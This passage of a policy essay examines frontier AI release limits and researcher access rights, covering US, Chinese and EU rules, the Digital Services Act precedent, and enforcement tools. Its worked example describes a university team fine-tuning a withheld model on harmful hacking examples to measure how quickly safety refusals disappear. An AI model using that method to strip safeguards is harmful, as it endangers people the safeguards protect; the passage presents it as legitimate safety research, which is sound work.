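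The published models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and unlikely to give away the company's secrets. By the proposal's own account, the range of models meeting all three conditions is narrow. At times there may be none, for instance if the best Chinese model is too dangerous to match. Safety tests would then have to take precedence over the release schedule, which would give a company that preferred to publish nothing an incentive to fail them.

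*Position* (2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also publish a much smaller "analog", distilled from that model and trained with the same data and objectives. The laboratory would publish the analog after a delay to address security concerns. The analog would be more useful to safety researchers than an unrelated open model, because a fault in the shared training might show up in both the analog and the frontier model. It would help less with behaviour that appears only in very large models, and developers would worry that it gave rivals an easy way to study their methods.

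### A university group applies to fine-tune a withheld model

Suppose a professor, two doctoral students and an engineer want to know whether a model's safety training survives further training. The developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model through an API in Europe, but has withheld the weights because of the model's hacking ability.

The group has three sets of training examples. One is ordinary programming work, one contains harmful hacking requests with helpful answers, and one is a mixture. It plans to train the model on each set three times, saving a copy at four points in each run. That produces 36 altered versions. The group will then put the same 500 harmful requests to all of them and to the original, which means

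37 × 500 = 18,500 answers

The answers would cost about $460, at 1,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. Nine training runs of two million tokens each would add $450 at the same price. A $1,000 credit would cover the whole study, so money isn't the main obstacle, at least if the developer sells fine-tuning at a similar price.

**Under the EU Code**, the exemption for similarly safe models doesn't apply, because the model beats the company's earlier ones on general and cyber tests. The professor has published on attacks against safeguards and should meet any reasonable criteria. But the company can still reject the application by saying it already has enough evaluators, and the measure provides no appeal.

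Suppose the company accepts the group and gives it API access to the public version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The public version refuses 98% of the group's requests, and the other refuses 3%. The difference measures the safeguards' effect, but the group wanted to know how quickly further training would undo them, so it asks to fine-tune the model. The company can reply that Measure 3.5 covers access to versions of the model and doesn't mention altering them. The group can argue that access isn't "adequate" if it rules out an attack listed in the Code, but the company will probably win unless the AI Office sides with the group.

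The study would succeed if the company agreed to host the training. It could run the group's examples in an isolated account, keep the altered versions on its own servers and delete them when the study ended. The harmful examples would need an exemption from the usual filters on training files. The group would report its results to the company and could normally publish within six weeks. To avoid a longer delay, it could publish the rate at which refusals disappeared but leave out the examples that worked best.

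**Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal**, nobody reviews the group's application because there isn't one. The company has claimed the antitrust protection and published a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. The group downloads it, rents four H200 chips and trains a small add-on to it. Two weeks cost

4 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $3 = $4,032

That is more than the hosted study would have cost, but the group can use any examples and publish whenever it likes. The group finds that refusals drop sharply after 200 steps.

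The group's finding is about the published model rather than the flagship, so the company can say that the flagship had better safety training, and the group can't check. An analog trained on the same data as the flagship would make that reply less convincing, though the difference in size might still matter. The group would do best to develop its method on the published model and then ask the company to run the finished test on the flagship. It would still need the company's permission, but only for that last step.

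The embedded programmes would not help the group either way. Both companies choose the organisations themselves and do not take applications from small groups, and a team with teaching duties could hardly move into OpenAI's offices for four months. METR or Apollo could run the group's test for it if they found the question interesting enough.

### Options and the objections they answer

| Design option | Objection it answers | Problem that remains |
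|---|---|---|
| Remote access on the developer's servers | Researchers could leak the weights | The developer can watch their work |
| Hosted fine-tuning, with altered versions deleted afterwards | A researcher could lose control of a dangerous version | The developer must lift some filters |
| Shallow access for many people, deep access for few | Nobody can define "researcher" fairly | Someone still has to choose the few |
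| Published criteria and an independent panel for appeals | Companies will admit only friendly critics | Panels can be slow |
| A levy or public fund | Evaluators depend on the company's money | They still depend on its permission |
| Legal and technical safe harbour | Researchers risk lawsuits or closed accounts | A company can waive only its own claims |
| A publication deadline | Companies can bury bad findings | Exceptions and redactions |
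| Confidential review of redactions | Trade secrets prevent outsiders from checking a report | More people know the secrets |
| Exemption for small developers | Access duties would burden start-ups | Their models get less scrutiny |
| Scheduled release of a safer open-weight model | Research access does nothing for small firms | The strongest model stays closed |
| A small analog of each frontier model | Results from unrelated open models may not apply | Some behaviour appears only in large models |

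## How release limits and access guarantees could be enforced

By early December 2026, the United States had mostly drafts and voluntary schemes for limiting releases. China had a registration duty in force and export controls in draft. The European Union had a binding law, but the European Commission had gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August. None of the three gives researchers a right to study a withheld model, so the best guide to enforcing a minimum level of access is a European law about social media.

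### United States

No federal statute clearly lets an agency stop a company from publishing weights because the model is dangerous. The nearest existing power is export control, which the government used in June against two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But American export rules generally exclude software and technical information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so they are poorly suited to restricting weights on a public website. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a release.

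The White House added a voluntary scheme in August, after a 2 June executive order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would test the leading American models for cybersecurity risks but exclude all open-weight models. They relied on three unnamed people, and the White House had not published the framework. MacCarthy's objection to such an exemption is weaker if open models are much less capable than closed ones.

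A draft Senate bill would go further by letting the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, according to a September Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the bill would cover. If the final text covered only the most capable models, a slightly weaker one could be released as a free download without any review.

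Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, specifies what should happen to a model that fails its tests, a question Amodei left open in July. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model's release or continued operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the evidence, and only the department could ask federal judges in Washington, DC, for an order. AI companies might pay the evaluators, which Truthout calls a conflict of interest.

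The word "imminent" could make this power nearly useless for open weights. The hypothetical model in the case for withholding had a 1% chance of enabling a $100 billion attack, and testing it before release was well worth the delay. But a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance of an attack by unknown people, perhaps two years after the download, is not an imminent risk. The standard suits a hosted model better, because the government can wait for clearer evidence and still have the company switch the model off.

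A court might also treat a ban on publishing weights as a limit on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and ruled that encryption source code was protected expression, though the court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Weights are harder to defend on this ground because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but people don't read the numbers in a weights file that way. Still, any American law that blocks publication would probably face this challenge.

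The November elections made a law more likely, though still not likely soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That leaves them short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has called demands to regulate AI a hoax.

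The FRONTIER Act is probably the bill to watch. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might advance it without her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues describe new requirements for incident reports and for audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but they do not mention a power to stop a release. A business group, Leadership Now Project, asked for such a power. Congress also has reasons to favour openness. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments, but the Senate draft would override whatever those states passed.

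### China

China already controls technology exports through a list. The current version, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number of others. The legal guide *AI出海与出口管制* explains that the Commerce Ministry can also temporarily ban or restrict an export that isn't on the list, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. So Webster was right to say in August, before the new draft, that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

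On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

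The weights of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November. The ranking condition is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone.

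These conditions measure China's technological lead much better than they measure danger. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters could fall below the size limit despite exceptional hacking ability, while a harmless larger model would exceed it. ChinaTalk therefore classes the rule on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Separate entries deal with danger more directly. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of certain AI tools that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and would require licences for AI that exceeds set benchmarks at finding software flaws. It would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require licences for those trained on less sensitive "important data".

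Two concessions in the draft would determine its effect on open release. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or an academic paper. A company publishing restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence, which would let the export proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Akin describes this licence as available only for restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a banned attack tool.

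Under these rules, a Chinese company with a 2.4-trillion-parameter model could let customers in Nairobi use it through an API, because the ministry doesn't count that as exporting the technology. It could also publish the weights worldwide under an automatic licence. But it would need an ordinary licence to install a private copy on the servers of one bank in Frankfurt. A rule written mainly to stop misuse would restrict the public release more than the bank's private copy.

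The draft is milder than the ministry's earlier discussions suggested. In July, Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials had talked to Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign users' downloads of weights. The ministry could still impose such limits by refusing the automatic licence in particular cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the concessions as settled until the final rules appear.

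One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or pass control of them to a foreign owner. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Registration gives the ministry information and a chance to object, but it isn't a licence. Registration seems to have been quick so far. On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

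Informal pressure may matter more than any of these rules. Ding and Anderson report that in early November China's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. They count this among several government signals that came before Chinese companies limited their models. Tencent and Moonshot released versions with weaker hacking abilities while the export ban was still a draft.

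### European Union

The EU's AI Act has lighter requirements for most open models. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other providers must prepare for regulators and customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with extra conditions for large businesses, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3.1 Pro, may not qualify as free and open-source.

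The exemption ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of China's proposed computing threshold, so the largest Chinese open models can face the EU's strictest duties while staying below it. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or learning that they will meet it, so the Commission can hear about a model before it is released.

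Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission does not approve releases in advance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

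Withdrawing a hosted model ends access to it, but existing copies of a withdrawn open-weight model stay in circulation. To prevent dangerous downloads, officials would need to intervene in the weeks between notification and release, and the Act gives the Commission no fixed period in which to do so.

The Act applies to foreign developers that place a model on the European market, and the Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as doing so. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be hard. A developer can also write a licence that excludes European users, as Meta did for some Llama models that handle images, but Europeans could still find the file. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then built the model into a product for the European market could become responsible for it in the developer's place.

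| Measure and status, early December 2026 | Who can stop a release | On what evidence | Weights already public or published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing scheme (voluntary) | Nobody | Cybersecurity tests | Reportedly exempts open-weight models |
| US Senate draft (no text) | The government, subject to court challenge | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Not settled |
| Anthropic's bill (proposal) | Federal judges, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above a harm threshold | An order could bind the company but not people with copies |
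| China's registration duty (in force) | Nobody through registration alone | The exporter's own report | Covers transfers out of China |
| China's export list (draft) | The Commerce Ministry | Computing, size, ranking, training data or listed use | Excludes public weights; doesn't reach foreign developers' own models |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission, usually after release | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Covers models offered in the EU; can't retrieve copies |

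### How European researchers get data from platforms

The closest working precedent for guaranteeing researchers a minimum of access is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers a right to data rather than to AI models, but the problem is similar because the company holds what researchers need, has real secrets to protect, and would often prefer not to be studied.

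A regulator decides which researchers can see data that isn't public. Researchers can apply to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for many large platforms is Ireland. They can also apply to the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. Researchers must also promise to publish the results free of charge.

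The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create significant security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides within a further 15 days. If researchers later break the conditions, the regulator can end their access after hearing their side.

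This would have helped the university group that wanted to fine-tune a withheld model. A regulator would have judged the professor's credentials, so the company could not have rejected the group by saying it already had enough evaluators. If the company objected that fine-tuning would expose its methods, it would have had to offer another form of access, perhaps training on its own servers with only the answers released. The group might still have waited a long time, because the regulator can take 80 working days to decide whether to make a request. An independent researcher with no institution would not have qualified.

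The process is simpler for public data, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and non-profit organisations qualify as well as universities. This is the part of Article 40 that has led to a penalty. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for a misleading verification badge, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' use of public data. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, for instance by scraping (copying pages automatically). That October, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok imposed burdensome procedures on researchers.

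The fine shows that the right can be enforced, but that enforcement can be slow. The Commission opened its case in December 2023, so researchers waited two years for a decision, which X then challenged in court. Private lawsuits are not reliably quicker. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International data about that month's German election, but X contested the order and the vote took place before the dispute ended. The regulator-run route opened only on 29 October 2025, five weeks before the fine, so the case against X provides almost no evidence about whether vetting by a regulator works better.

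Fining American companies also has political consequences. Later in December 2025, the American government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country, accusing him and others of censorship. A European rule guaranteeing minimum access to AI models would also mostly bind American companies.

### Fines and the alternatives to them

A fine deters a company only if it outweighs what the company gains by refusing. Suppose a research programme costs $5 million a year and a case takes two years, so that a company saves $10 million by refusing access. If there is a one in four chance of a penalty, the fine must exceed

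$10 million ÷ 0.25 = $40 million

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a limit of 3% would allow a fine of $600 million, which is ample. But if the company expects researchers to find a fault that would cost it $200 million in sales, the fine would have to exceed

$210 million ÷ 0.25 = $840 million

and the limit would be too low. The companies with most to hide are therefore the hardest to deter with a single fine. Daily penalties help, because they keep growing until the company opens the door. The Digital Services Act allows up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for this company would be about $2.7 million a day.

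Governments have other ways to secure access, and some need no finding of guilt.

| Tool | Whom it moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single fine | Any company within the regulator's reach | Slow, and may cost less than a bad finding |
| Daily penalty | A company that is still refusing | Needs a clear order to comply with |
| Condition on public contracts | Companies that sell to government | The buyer may need the model too much to walk away |
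| Condition on subsidised computing | Start-ups, universities and national projects | The richest developers don't need the subsidy |
| Condition on legal protection | Companies that want the protection | Others can ignore it |
| Independent audit | Companies that care about customers and investors | Finds a breach but doesn't punish it |
| Published refusal rates | Companies that care about their reputation | Companies can make the numbers look better |

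Contract conditions are probably the quickest to introduce. A health ministry could agree to buy a hosted model only if the developer gives access to researchers chosen by an independent body, and could write the number of places and the waiting time into the contract. Ending the contract would also hurt the ministry, especially once hospitals relied on the model. A smaller remedy, such as withholding 5% of each payment until the developer complies, would be easier to use and therefore a more credible threat.

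A start-up could agree to research access, and to safety tests before any open release, in return for subsidised use of a public supercomputer to train its model. Subsidised computing is one of the few tools that could support both access guarantees and release limits, but it would give governments no leverage over OpenAI or Google. Legal protection might give them some. The Manhattan Institute has proposed offering companies antitrust protection in exchange for open releases, and a government could withdraw that protection from a company that stopped cooperating.

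Audits and published figures cost less than litigation and make the other tools easier to use. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor of an access programme could apply under an assumed name, check whether researchers get the same model as customers, and read the reasons for rejecting applications.

An overall refusal rate can hide how often a company refuses deep access to its models. Suppose a company receives 120 applications for API credits and 80 for access to a model's internals, and accepts all of the first group and 16 of the second. Its overall refusal rate is 64 out of 200, or 32%, but it has refused 80% of the people who asked for deep access. The company should therefore report refusal rates, waiting times and reasons for refusal separately for each level of access. Even then, some researchers may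 not apply because they expect a refusal, and they would not be counted in these figures.

A workable guarantee of minimum access for researchers could start with published figures and contract conditions, and reserve daily penalties for companies that defy a regulator's decision. With fines alone, researchers would have to wait for a case like X's to end.

### Mistakes that can be corrected and mistakes that can't

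Regulators can later correct a company's wrongful refusal of access, but they cannot recall dangerous weights that they wrongly allowed a company to publish. A researcher who gets access six months late has lost that time, and perhaps a grant, but she can still do her study.

A regulator with power over releases has to act quickly and on incomplete evidence. It could be allowed to hold a release for, say, 30 days, after which the hold would end unless the regulator persuaded a court to extend it. A wrongful hold also harms people, and without a deadline the regulator could delay a harmless model indefinitely. Fining the developer after a release is a weak substitute for a hold. A fine might deter the next release, but it doesn't reduce the harm from this one, and a small developer may be unable to pay.

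Access disputes can allow more time for argument. If a researcher wants only shallow access, such as through an API, a regulator could grant it while the company's objection is pending, since the provider can close the account if the objection succeeds. The regulator should not let a researcher download the weights while an objection is pending, because a leak would be permanent.

A company that loses an access case after a year may already have retired the model the researcher wanted to study, or replaced it with a version that no longer has the fault. On the day the researcher files her complaint, a regulator could order the company to keep the disputed version available until the appeal is over. The company would need some storage and a few chips to do this.
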